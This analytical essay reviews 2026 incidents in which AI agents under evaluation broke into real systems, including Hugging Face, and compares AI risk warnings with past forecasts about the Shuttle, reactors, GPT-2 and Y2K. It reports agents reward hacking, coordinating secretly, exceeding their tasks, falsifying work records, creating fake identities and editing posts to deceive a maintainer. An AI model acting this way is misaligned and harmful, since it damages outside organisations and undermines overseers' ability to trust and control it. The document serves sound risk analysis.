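In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, although no person had ordered the attack. The agents had reached the internet during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company had not intended to release.

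OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Those 700 were at most a few per cent of all the agents, but they included the vast majority of those using the message board at the time.

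According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application on another company's cloud service and took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, some of which were impossible, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Unable to succeed honestly, the agents looked for ways to cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI thinks the agents were mainly looking for solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic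 scorer worked. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task. The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own work, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records METR examined.

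METR's findings are limited because three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, the company could redact non-public information, and AI agents did much of the reading. METR says these agents are often unreliable.

OpenAI could have intervened earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity, but they advised that the test could continue. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

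### Two more sets of tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, but the chance that a model will attack a real target when it finds one could be higher, because many of the runs may never have led to a real target.

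Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment, the models did have access, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. The three models responded in different ways to signs that these systems were not part of it.

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on each time. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three cases.
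- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company. It had noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

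Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That is fair for a model that never doubts it is in a simulation, but harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which knew the system was real. The company did not notice the incidents for up to three months, and neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed them.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in the last week of July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The other nine runs must therefore have involved Mythos 5, which took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its 43 runs, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. Most of the 19 actions were part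 of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

In that effort, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

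AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it was unclear whether models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed, so the error only partly explains the misbehaviour.

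### Reports from September to November

More incidents came to light in the autumn. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a government health statistics website, though there was no sign of patient records. Carlson's *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (2026) adds that an agent in training or testing altered another organisation's database.

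The facts of some other cases are less clear. Spain's data protection agency is investigating an allegation that an agent logged in to a system, found a flaw and used it to reach personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*). India's cybersecurity agency also warned that agents had accessed confidential company data (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns*).

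By November, much of the news was about attackers using agents. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes an incident, reported by Microsoft, in which an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for exposed passwords to extracting secrets from a cloud service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, most of which exploited familiar weaknesses. South Korea's financial regulator counted 40 hacking incidents at 37 companies in about five weeks, but nobody has established how many involved AI.

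The most alarming claims have the least support. A security consultant told CNN that a swarm of agents had stolen data from one of his customers and encrypted all its files within 14 minutes. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified his account or named the company. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says that OpenAI and Anthropic "could be investigating tens of thousands of security breaches" by their agents. Without knowing what counts as a breach, readers can't tell whether that means tens of thousands of cases like the one involving Hugging Face or mostly failed attempts and minor rule-breaking.

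### The scenarios against the record

The table compares OpenAI's 2023 scenarios and Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment with the better-documented incidents.

| What the scenario said AI might do | Date of scenario | Has it happened outside simulation? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make hackers more than twice as fast | December 2023 | Yes, in the 2025 espionage campaign | About 30 organisations targeted, a small number breached |
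| Find and exploit valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help | December 2023 | Yes, if Hugging Face counts as well defended | Code run on 41 servers, four private repositories copied |
| Devise a new kind of attack on such systems from a general goal | December 2023 | Arguably, at Hugging Face | The same damage |
| Find working exploits for all software | December 2023 | No | None |
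| Acquire resources | December 2023 | Partly: Mythos 5 opened accounts but failed to get money | Malicious package ran on 15 systems |
| Deceive people (an ability OpenAI planned to test) | December 2023 | Yes, in AISI's tests | None found |
| Blackmail someone to avoid being replaced | May 2025 | Not in these incidents | None |
| Copy itself out of its developer's control | December 2023 | Not in these incidents | None |
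| Survive and multiply on the internet | December 2023 | Not in these incidents | None |
| Do AI research with no human help | December 2023 | No: METR found people still in control at Anthropic | None |
| Cause a catastrophe, as OpenAI defined it | December 2023 | No | None |

Three of the 11 scenarios have happened, two have arguably or partly happened, and six have not. The proportion means little, because splitting or merging rows would change it. The severity of the scenarios is more informative, since nearly everything that has clearly happened comes from the less severe levels. We would expect this if AI were becoming more capable, whether or not it was heading for a catastrophe.

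### How impressive the matches are

Safety teams can fairly say they named this kind of failure before it happened. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its next model, it pointed out that it had published its framework well before models came close to such abilities. AISI describes the behaviour it observed as a kind of deception that was "largely theoretical" until recently. Anyone who dismissed these scenarios as science fiction in 2023 should now give the teams more credit.

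Some matches were almost certain to appear, though. If a document lists 20 independent events, each with a 30% chance of happening within three years whether or not AI is especially dangerous, six will happen on average, and the chance of at least one happening is over 99.9%. OpenAI's levels are also easier to match because they cover only what a model could do, not whether it would do it unprompted.

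The value of a correct prediction also depends on what other people were predicting. Few sceptics would have denied in 2023 that better AI would help hackers, so the espionage campaign is weak evidence for either side. The July incidents are better evidence for the signal claim, because someone who thought of AI models as tools that do as they are told would not have expected hundreds of them to attack an outside company to cheat on a test.

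Safety teams did not foresee those incidents in much detail either. OpenAI's framework included possible tests for reward hacking and for whether a model could access its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But its risk levels don't describe separate agents finding one another and pooling their work. The framework also treated testing unprotected models as a way to measure danger, and in July the tests caused the harm. Anthropic now says it needs to change how it models threats from test environments.

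The blackmail experiment partly predicted what happened. AISI's agent tried to manipulate a real person, much as Claude Opus 4 had tried to manipulate an imaginary one. But the model in the experiment was about to be replaced, while the agents in July were trying to finish a task. The main cause of the Hugging Face attack was reward hacking, which is much less dramatic than blackmail and which OpenAI traces back to a game-playing program from about ten years ago. Willison calls the blackmail one of the "most entertaining details" in Anthropic's report and says it attracted a lot of media attention. A vivid scenario can therefore help people take a danger seriously while giving them the wrong idea of how it will arise.

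### Tests without the usual safeguards

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all turned off protections that the public versions of the models have. Anthropic says those protections would have blocked what its models did, and OpenAI says its own would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. If the companies are right, the incidents are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer's AI agent will do. Misconfigured tests and impossible tasks also made misbehaviour more likely.

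This objection is weaker against the scenarios that worry safety teams most. In Anthropic's threat model of automated research, the danger comes from powerful models working inside the company before release, as OpenAI's research model was. AISI also warns that harm may come from agents in internal research settings as well as from people misusing public products. Human error is also part of the danger. Boaz Barak suspects that a catastrophe, if one happened, would come from a "hot mess" of smaller failures, and a misconfigured test that nobody noticed for months is the sort of failure that could contribute.

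The July reports are also less independent than they look. Mythos 5 appears in both Anthropic's and AISI's reports, and GPT-5.6 Sol in both AISI's and OpenAI's. All the tests asked models to break into something, and Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Other companies may have similar incidents in unchecked records. Together, the reports are stronger evidence than any one alone, but much weaker than three independent confirmations would be.

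### From a break-in to a catastrophe

People can agree on everything in the incident reports and still draw different conclusions. In an example with invented numbers, two people think they are equally likely to live in a dangerous world, where AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, or a safe one, where the chance is 0.5%. Both start with an overall estimate of about 10%. They also agree that incidents like those in July had a 90% chance of happening in the dangerous world.

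The first person thinks careless testing would probably produce such incidents in the safe world too, and puts the chance at 60%. That makes the incidents only 1.5 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one, so this person's estimate of catastrophe rises from 10% to 12%. The second person had expected well-trained models in a safe world to stop at the limits of their task, and puts the chance of such incidents there at 10%. That makes the incidents nine times as likely in the dangerous world, so this person's estimate rises to 18%.

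People's starting estimates matter even more. Someone who agreed with the second person about the incidents, but had initially given the dangerous world only a 1% chance, would roughly triple their estimate, from 0.7% to about 2%, and still be far below the others.

Artem Dinaburg sees the break-ins as security incidents that better practice can address, which is close to the first person's reading. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" showing that, without proper safeguards, agents can now take dangerous actions that nobody directed. These views are compatible, since better security could have stopped the attack and the agents did something no one had asked for. The disagreement is over whether security will keep up as models improve.

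People also disagree about what the agents were doing. At Hugging Face, the agents mostly broke rules to finish a task. Barak would worry more about agents pursuing an unrelated goal, so he could accept every fact in the reports without changing his mind. Anthropic likewise found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own.

Some of the behaviour at OpenAI is harder to classify. The company found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering passwords and access for the group. One noted that it had "diverged" from its original task. This looks like an early example of instrumental convergence to someone who believes in it, because passwords and access are useful for almost any goal. A sceptic can answer that the group was still only trying to pass the test. The falsified records are similarly open to dispute, since the agents were hiding their cheating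 from a scorer, and it isn't clear that they would hide a more serious plan from people.

The incidents may also have made a catastrophe less likely by prompting better safeguards. OpenAI has since restricted internet access and expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning, and AISI is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions in real time. If the first person in the example believed that such changes had removed a quarter of the risk, their estimate would fall from 12% to 9%, slightly below where it started.

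Future incidents could provide better evidence than those of July for choosing between the two readings. If an agent in an ordinary product attacked outsiders while its safeguards were on and it had a task it could solve honestly, the attack would be much harder to blame on testing. It would be more worrying still if an agent copied itself elsewhere to keep running after its developer stopped it, because that is one of the steps in the table that no agent in these incidents is known to have taken. If models become far more capable over several years and people look carefully but find neither kind of incident, the first person's reading of July will seem the better one.

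## Earlier alarms in AI and in other fields

Researchers can't yet check forecasts of AI catastrophe, but they can compare many other warnings with what happened, including warnings about rockets, reactors and earlier AI models. The cases here are famous ones rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often planners are right, but they can help explain why some estimates held up better than others.

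### The model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but refused to release the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use such models to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). OpenAI gave no probabilities for these misuses. It called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

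OpenAI then released larger and larger versions, ending with the full model in November, while it looked for evidence that the fear was justified. Some of what it learned about the model's abilities was worrying. In August, it reported Cornell research in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had helped select GPT-2's samples, as a propagandist would. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute also showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their ideology.

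OpenAI found much less evidence that anyone was misusing the model. It monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). It found discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no sign that these people had the skill or resources to carry them out. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. The warning may therefore have given some people the idea. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

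That finding has two weaknesses. Public forums reveal little about what governments do, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. OpenAI had also kept the strongest version from the public for nine months, so the lack of misuse in that period is weak evidence of what would have happened if it had released everything in February. But withholding the model didn't stop others from building similar ones. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and one group published a similar model. No wave of GPT-2 propaganda is known to have followed the full release either, so this was probably a false alarm about that model.

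Critics at the time objected to how OpenAI had presented the danger. EFF, a digital rights group, complained that hinting at dangers without backing them up was risky. Oren Etzioni, who ran an institute that had itself released a model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave a reason for the decision that had little to do with GPT-2, saying that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. Setting such an example can be worthwhile even if the danger is small, but people who took the decision as a forecast would have overestimated the danger.

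### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

A similar fear returned on a larger scale before the 2024 elections. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said AI was amplifying it. Many people expected deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) to mislead voters.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examines all 78 cases in WIRED's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making a similar fake without AI, such as by hiring a voice actor or a photo editor, would have cost no more than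 a few hundred dollars.

The best-known fake was a phone message that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact, the street magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such savings hardly matter, because making a falsehood was never the expensive part. Someone still has to get it in front of people, and it mostly convinces those who already agree. Their argument explains why crude edits, such as slowing down a politician's speech to make her sound drunk, were about seven times as common as AI fakes in one collection of misinformation about the US election.

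Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a flood of effective misinformation, so they were partly evaluating their own forecast. They also counted only known cases. Another list, covering a slightly longer period, had 133 entries. Neither list measures how many votes changed. Still, if deepfakes had decided elections as people feared, somebody would probably have found a clear example, and Kapoor and Narayanan knew of none.

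Much of this alarm came from journalists and public bodies rather than AI safety teams, so it is only indirect evidence about the teams' judgement. The teams did share some of the concern. OpenAI rated its own models for persuasion until it dropped the category.

### What changed by 2026

Campaigns used far more AI in the US midterm elections of November 2026 than in 2024. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 to over $187 million. Researchers at Wesleyan University produced the estimate. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that they found the advertisements through press reports, AI disclaimers and their own monitoring, and that the total is an undercount. More disclaimers and closer attention may explain some of the increase,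 but could hardly explain all of it.

In October, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) warned about deepfakes in the midterms and noted that experts had given similar warnings in 2024. The vote then passed without major disruption. More than 90% of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists interviewed for KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought the ads had made little difference, partly because many were absurd.

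Nobody has measured the effect, though. An advertisement that won over one voter in a hundred would matter in a close race but be hard to notice in a landslide like this one. Election results for the Texas Republican Ken Paxton don't show what AI advertisements did either. He won his primary after supporters used AI to show his opponent dancing with a Democrat, then lost the general election after more AI advertisements.

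One of the fears from 2019 has come true in a limited way. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped that autumn. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories, some of which legitimate outlets published. There is still no evidence that the stories changed many minds. The operation closely matches the first item on OpenAI's GPT-2 list, but it happened seven years later and used a far more capable model. The 2019 planners described the misuse correctly and acted as if it might be imminent.

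In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* notes that no major developer had withheld a model as too dangerous since GPT-2. The evidence of danger was much stronger for Mythos than for GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Anthropic reported that Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, compared with two in several hundred attempts by the previous model. Software maintainers outside Anthropic had also noticed that AI-written reports of flaws had suddenly become good.

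In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus sees the same publicity routine as in 2019, because Anthropic later added safeguards and sold a Mythos model to anyone who could pay. But Anthropic had said from the start it planned to release such models once safeguards were ready, so the later release doesn't show that the warning was insincere or the danger imaginary. The hacking warning also came true much sooner than the one about false news. By the end of July, the successor model Mythos 5 had broken into real systems during Anthropic's own tests.

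### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. In his appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

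The programme ended in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, Challenger and Columbia. The table shows how likely that record was under each estimate, assuming the flights were independent.

| | If the risk was 1 in 100 | If the risk was 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of losses in 135 flights | 1.35 | 0.00135 |
| Chance of losing two or more | 39% | about 1 in a million |
| Chance of losing at least one in the 110 flights after Challenger | 67% | about 0.1% |

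The last row is the fairest test, because Feynman collected several of the engineers' estimates after Challenger had exploded, when a high figure was easier to give, but none of the engineers knew that Columbia would be lost. Even they may have underestimated the risk in the early years, since a NASA analysis near the end of the programme put the risk on the first flights at roughly 1 in 10.

The engineers had evidence for their estimate. A safety officer at the launch site found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. After allowing for early designs that engineers had since corrected and for the special care NASA would take, he concluded that a failure rate of 1 in 100 might be achievable but 1 in 1,000 probably was not. Managers had no comparable record for their figure. Feynman suspected that they either wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection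 or were astonishingly out of touch with their engineers.

NASA also had a precursor and misread it. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Officials noted that the erosion was only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman later objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was happening that nobody understood. The night before Challenger launched, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, but their managers overruled them, and a seal failed the next morning.

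People who take AI safety teams seriously can fairly cite the Shuttle, where worried technical staff were right and a reassuring institution was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The comparison is weaker for extinction risk, because the staff's 1 in 100 estimate rested on thousands of launches and no such record exists for superintelligent AI.

### Nuclear reactors

Reactor planners in the 1970s were in a position closer to that of AI safety teams. They wanted to estimate how often a reactor core would melt, but no large commercial reactor had yet had such an accident. The Reactor Safety Study (1975), which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, broke accidents into steps. Its analysts had data on how often pumps, valves and power supplies failed, and combined those rates to estimate about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year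 is one reactor running for a year.

Commercial reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States. Whether the estimate was too low depends on what counts as an accident.

| What to count | Number | Average expected from the study's rate | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| US water-cooled power reactors (Three Mile Island, 1979) | 1 | about 0.25 | about 22% |
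| Accidents worldwide (adding Chernobyl and Fukushima) | 3 | about 1 | about 8% |
| Reactors worldwide (three melted at Fukushima) | 5 | about 1 | about 0.4% |

The count rises to about a dozen if it includes experimental reactors and partial meltdowns from the industry's early years. Counting each reactor separately is misleading in the other direction, because a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima and the 0.4% figure is calculated as if they were independent.

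Defenders of the study object to including Chernobyl because the study covered American designs, and the Soviet reactor lacked the strong containment building that those designs have. That is a good defence of the study, but it is less help to someone who wants to know how often the world will have a nuclear disaster, because the world's reactors include badly designed ones. A company's "low" rating for its own AI model has the same limitation, since a catastrophe could come from a less careful developer.

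Experts had criticised the number before any of these accidents. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and that the group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault, a valve that stuck open, and operators made it worse because they misunderstood what was happening. The study was better at identifying the sources of risk than at estimating how often an accident would happen. It had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that designers had concentrated on.

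### Intelligence forecasts

Intelligence analysts are the closest group to AI safety teams with a published record. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts distinguished very well between events that happened and events that didn't, and senior analysts did better than junior ones. They were also very well calibrated. Their main fault was underconfidence, although people whose job is to warn might be expected to overstate danger. Their probabilities were too close to 50%.

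Underconfidence makes warnings about likely events too weak and warnings about unlikely events too strong. Analysts who give a set of events an 80% chance have underestimated how likely they were if 90% happen, while those who give a set of dangers a 10% chance have overestimated the risk if only 4% happen. Mandel and Barnes found more underconfidence in forecasts that mattered more for policy. AI sceptics could therefore accept that professional warners are generally accurate and still suspect them of exaggerating the risk of rare disasters.

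These analysts had advantages that AI safety teams lack when they think about extinction. They knew their regions well, most of their questions resembled earlier ones, such as whether a government would survive, and they could later check their forecasts against what happened. Barnes had directed the unit that produced the forecasts, so the result calls for some caution, but few organisations have published anything comparable about their own predictions.

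### Plans that mainly reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that many official disaster plans are "fantasy documents". An organisation writes one when it must show that it can control a danger but has little or no experience of doing so. Such a plan looks like the product of ordinary expertise and persuades regulators and the public to let the work go ahead.

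One of Clarke's cases is the oil industry's planning for spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska. The industry had handled small spills, so its plans for those rested on experience. It had also written a plan for a very large spill that specified the equipment it would use and how much oil it would recover. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled about 11 million US gallons. The response barge was out of service, the equipment arrived late, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

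Clarke also wrote about Cold War plans to move millions of Americans out of cities before a nuclear attack. Those plans described a horrifying event but presented it as something the country could survive. A detailed disaster scenario can therefore make people underestimate a danger if the same document makes the response look more reliable than it is.

Clarke's argument fits AI companies' risk reports better than it fits their employees' warnings. A company that wants to keep training and selling models has an incentive to conclude that the risk is low and its safeguards are adequate, and it has no experience of containing a superintelligent system. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning such a system is the opposite of what Clarke calls a fantasy document. But Clarke's test is whether planners have relevant experience, whatever their motives, so parts of the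 reports can pass it. Companies have already dealt with break-ins by their own AI agents and can use what went wrong to plan for future ones.

### The argument from failed prophecies

Many sceptics start from the record of past doom predictions. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as earlier technologies or trends that people expected to destroy civilisation, and remarks that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply". In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, the economist Jeffrey Miron recalls a panic in the 1960s that automation would cause mass unemployment. He allows that AI could be different but would bet against it. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* adds that frightening stories attract larger audiences than happy ones, so companies and commentators keep producing them. On this account,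 such warnings would appear about as often whether or not the danger was real, so they are weak evidence of it.

In *Atomic Obsession* (2009), the political scientist John Mueller argues that experts have exaggerated nuclear dangers since 1945. He quotes the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow, who said in 1960 that it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

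Snow's prediction was badly overconfident, but it applied only if governments reached no agreement on nuclear tests and the arms race accelerated. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The treaty didn't end the arms race, so it is only a partial defense of his forecast. Still, lists of failed predictions usually leave out such conditions.

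Lists like these are also selective, because people retell wrong warnings as stories about foolish experts but tend to remember the disaster rather than the warning when one proves right. In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. Covid-19 appeared within months and killed fewer people than that, but the board was right about the kind of disaster and about how poorly governments had prepared.

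Some entries on the lists, such as nuclear war and severe warming, have not failed, because they had no deadline and could still happen. Palladium's own history also suggests that people don't always expect new technology to end the world. It finds no such popular fear during the Industrial Revolution or when trains and electric light arrived. The fear began after the First World War, when many writers thought that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Civilisation survived, but some of them had foreseen the bombing of cities, and the next war killed tens of millions of people. Taking these writers half seriously would have prepared someone better than dismissing them as prophets of doom.

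Even a long list of failures can't bring the probability very low. A simple rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened in n attempts is

1 / (n + 2)

After ten failed prophecies, Laplace's rule of succession gives the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of coming true, or about 8%. The figure falls to 1% only after 98 failures. The rule assumes that every success rate was equally plausible at the start and that AI belongs with the other cases. Both assumptions are doubtful, so the 8% is not very reliable. But ten or twenty failed prophecies alone can't justify a figure such as 0.01%. A sceptic who puts the risk that low needs specific reasons to think AI is that safe, and Palladium accepts that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning.

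Some defenders of AI warnings go further and say that our survival so far is no evidence that the risk was low. Anyone alive to compile a list of extinction forecasts will find only failed ones, whether extinction had been likely or nearly impossible. Philosophers disagree about how much this effect weakens the evidence from survival. If it removes that evidence entirely, surviving a decade doesn't justify even the slight shift from 50:50 to 47:53.

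This reply doesn't apply to most of the famous failed predictions. Billions of people would have survived mass starvation or the end of oil and noticed it, so the fact that neither happened is ordinary evidence against the people who predicted them. The reply also doesn't apply to a threat model in which large but survivable disasters come first, because if that model is right, survivors should be able to see those disasters in the record.

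### The year 2000 bug

People on both sides of the debate often cite the year 2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so in January 2000 they might have treated "00" as 1900. Programmers feared failures in banks, hospitals and power grids. Governments and companies spent years finding and repairing the code, which the US Commerce Department estimated cost about $100 billion in the United States alone. Few serious problems occurred when the date came.

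The quiet new year was almost equally likely whether repairs had fixed the Y2K bug or the danger had been small all along. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bug had a 30% chance of causing a national disaster in a country that did nothing and a 1% chance in a country that made repairs. If the sceptics are right, the chance was 1% with or without repairs. A country that made repairs then had a 99% chance of a quiet January on either view, so its experience isn't evidence for one over the other.

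A natural test is to look at countries that did little to prepare for Y2K. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that countries that made far less effort than the United States or Australia had no more trouble. Italy, Russia and South Korea are the usual examples. With the invented numbers, a quiet January 2000 in an unprepared country has a probability of 70% if the danger was real and 99% if it wasn't, which favours the sceptics by about 1.4 to 1. Five such countries would favour them by nearly six to one if their outcomes were independent.

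Countries shared software, so their results were not independent. An Italian bank that bought its programs from an American supplier could receive the repaired version without paying for its own repairs. Countries that started late could learn from others which machines really failed, and skip the rest. Some relied less on computers and could still run equipment by hand. The comparison is decent evidence that the last billions spent in the most cautious countries achieved little, but poor evidence that no repairs were needed.

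The Y2K bug caused failures where people missed it. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them wrongly received a low-risk result in a test for Down's syndrome. The harm was serious but small in scale, which is roughly what one would expect if the bug was real and the predictions of collapse were exaggerated.

Programmers could also test the danger without waiting, by copying a system, setting its clock forward to January 2000 and watching whether it failed. As they made repairs, governments became confident that disaster was unlikely, though the public remained nervous. Planners and forecasters who revise their estimates in this way have a better record than the alarm alone suggests.

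AI safety teams similarly test a model with its safeguards off to see what the safeguards prevent. This is harder than testing a copy of a payroll system, because a model can detect the test and behave differently. It can also break out of the test environment, as AI agents did in July 2026.

### What AI safety teams have and lack

These cases are too few to prove which features made an estimate reliable, but the evidence behind them differed markedly. The Shuttle engineers and the intelligence analysts had records of similar events and could soon learn whether they had been right. The reactor analysts had data on parts but none on whole accidents, and their estimate was much less certain than it looked. GPT-2's developers could measure how convincing its articles were but had little evidence about who would use them.

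Data and feedback were not enough to correct the estimate made by NASA's managers. The managers could see the same launches as the engineers, and each safe return seemed to confirm that they were right. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, there was still a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, so the flights before the Challenger disaster did little to show which estimate was right. The managers were not independent of the launch schedule or the need to defend the programme. The engineers were on the same payroll, so independence can depend on who is free to write down an unwelcome number and whether anyone has to act on it.

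AI safety teams have these features for some of their work and not for the rest.

| What a team estimates | Operating data | Feedback | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a model can do a task | Plenty, from tests | Within days | Outsiders can repeat many of the tests |
| How often agents break rules | Growing, as in the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed | Weeks or months, if someone looks | Companies decide what most outsiders see |
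| Whether safeguards would stop a determined attacker | Some, from staged attacks | Uneven, because successful attackers keep quiet | Mostly the company's own judgement |
| Whether AI will cause human extinction | None | None in time to be useful | Staff can speak publicly, but their employer holds much of the evidence |

The wet-lab trial in biology replaced a guess about what beginners could do with a count of what they did, which shows that a team can sometimes move a question up this table. No experiment can do this for extinction. But teams could examine their own near misses as NASA should have examined the eroded seals, by asking what each one reveals about the system rather than how much margin was left.

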